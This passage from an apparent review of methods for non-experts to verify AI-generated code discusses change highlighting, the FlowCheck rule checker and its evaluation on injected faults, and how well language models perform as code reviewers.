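Highlighting should help most with regressions. If a revision of the tennis query dropped the condition on the winner's hand along with the one on the loser's, the user would see two deletions after asking for one. Highlighting would not mark an error that had been there since the first round, and a user who trusted the highlights might stop reading the rest of the text. It would also miss any change that the explanation doesn't mention.

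Highlighting changes would be easy to build and reliable for explanations made by fixed rules, as in STEPS, because those explanations change only when the query does. A language model may word the same query differently each time, so a simple comparison of two restated questions would also highlight differences that don't reflect a change in the query.

In an application, users would need to see changes in parts they hadn't asked about, which a list of edited files would not show. Ziegler and colleagues' participants largely ignored Copilot's summaries of its edits, and a person who can't read code has even less use for them. A notice such as "speakers can now be booked twice" would help much more, but to write it, the system would have to work out how the edit affected the user.

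### Rules about what a click should change

FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues built after watching features break in vibe-coded applications, lets users state what they expect in terms of the screen. In the shop where a "Discount applied!" message appears but the total stays the same, the user would go through these steps:

1. Click the "Apply" button to choose it as the action.
2. Click the cart total to choose it as the thing that should change.
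3. Specify, if they wish, that the new total should depend on the promotional code, or that it should still be there after the page reloads.

Users can also state that something must not happen, such as that applying a promotional code should not change the number of items in the cart. FlowCheck turns each rule into searches of the program's code, using an analysis engine called CodeQL. For the discount, it looks for a route through the program from the button to the total, then checks that every such route updates the total and that the new value depends on the promotional code. The faulty program updates only the message, so it fails. The same program and rule always give the same result, whereas a language model's judgment can vary.

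The analysis traces where a value comes from but does not check the arithmetic, so a program that took off 80% instead of 20% would pass. Users also have to word rules carefully. A correct program that leaves the total unchanged when the discount code is invalid would break the rule that clicking "Apply" always updates the total. The user can add a condition, but only after realising the rule needs one.

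To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four applications modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 rules for each application, and then guided an agent to introduce 30 faults that broke about half the rules. FlowCheck caught all 30 and raised no false alarms.

Catching all 30 faults shows that the tool translates rules into searches reliably, though with so few faults the true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%. Every fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written, so the result doesn't show that users would catch as many. A user who hadn't thought of the rule would have missed the fault. No end users took part in the evaluation, and Vir and colleagues list a user study as future work.

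The rules also can't express many real failures. Only 11 of the 23 failures from the study that preceded the tool could be fully expressed and checked. Because the analysis doesn't run the program, it can't confirm exact values, the timing of events or what an outside service returns, and it has trouble with dragging and swiping. React and Vue, two popular frameworks, assemble the page while the program runs, so the analysis can't fully check applications built with them, including many that non-experts would want to check.

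### A second model as reviewer

The easiest check is to ask another model to find the bugs. Vir and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro on the same 30 faults, using three prompts of increasing detail. In the shortest, they named a well-known application that the program resembled and asked whether there were any bugs. In the longest, they listed the features the user had requested and told the model to check unusual values, every type of user and every branch of the code. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 faults with the longest prompt, but most results were far lower.

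The models were good at finding mistakes confined to a few lines, such as a wrong value or saved favourites that the program never loaded again. They were less reliable in two situations:

- **Only one branch was wrong.** A booking page updated the total cost for up to four guests but not for larger groups.
- **Two features interfered with each other.** Applying a promotional code set a stored summary of the cart to zero, and the checkout page later read that summary.

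A user who tries the application with two guests and no promotional code would miss both, so reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors as casual testing does.

With the longest prompt, models sometimes reported a fault but gave reasons to treat it as harmless. In one application, the button for saving a laptop as a favourite did nothing for business customers. One model reported this but described the code responsible as "dead code, not a defect", because the program was currently set to treat everyone as a free customer. The fault would indeed affect nobody until that setting changed, but a non-expert can't judge whether such a reason justifies dismissing a fault.

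The comparison with FlowCheck is uneven. FlowCheck had the exact rule that each fault broke, whereas the models had at most a list of features. However, the models had the advantage of prior information about how a shop like Amazon should behave. In practice they would often have less information, for example about one school's rules for its trips. Each combination of model and prompt ran only once, so the scores could change on a second attempt.

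Having a model write the rules combines the two approaches. On the Amazon-like application, which had seven faults, this raised the number found from 5 to 6 for Claude, from 3 to 5 for DeepSeek and from 3 to 4 for Gemini. But many of the rules were unusable. Between 34% and 44% of Claude's were valid, and most of the rest had syntax errors or referred to parts of the program that didn't exist. DeepSeek also reported two or three faults per run that weren't there. The experiment covered only one application.

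### Who supplies the right answer

A second model doesn't remove the need for someone who knows the right answer. If the request left something out, the second model also has to guess what the user meant, and may make the same guess as the first. If it objects to the code, the user has to decide whether the objection is right. A model that writes its own rules or tests has the same problem. Reviewing models are still useful for catching plain programming mistakes, which are wrong whatever the user intended.

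Intermediate results and highlighted changes show users where to look, but users must still decide whether something is wrong. These checks should therefore mainly help users who would recognise the mistake on seeing it.

Small examples and clarifying questions do make it easier for users to provide the knowledge. The students in Zhong and colleagues' study could not have written or read the query about cats and dogs, but they could tell that neither Alice owned both. The objection is wrong here, because people can know the right answer to a small case without knowing how to solve the general one. It is correct when even small cases are hard. For example, a user who doesn't know that 1 is not a prime number will confirm a test that counts it as one.

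FlowCheck falls between the two groups. Users know what a button is for, so they could probably state many of the rules, but they have to think of each rule before the tool can check it. Tests chosen by a system don't require the user to anticipate the problem.

In the earlier example, users missed 65% of errors after reading an explanation once and 51% after reading it three times. To estimate the value of adding even a modest check, suppose it catches 40% of errors, close to the reduction that Zhong and colleagues' students achieved. If the check is equally likely to catch errors the reader noticed and errors the reader missed, one reading plus the check misses 39%. If it catches mostly errors that readers notice anyway, the combination could miss as many as 60%. Examples that target details missing from the explanation, such as ties, should bring the figure closer to 39%.

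Tests and rules also let the system keep the user's answers. If it stores each answer as a test, someone who adds one rule in each of 20 rounds gives 20 answers, and the computer does the 210 checks needed to test every rule so far in each round. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest keeping approved tests for this purpose. When a stored test fails, the user still has to decide whether the revision broke something or they have changed their mind about what the program should do.
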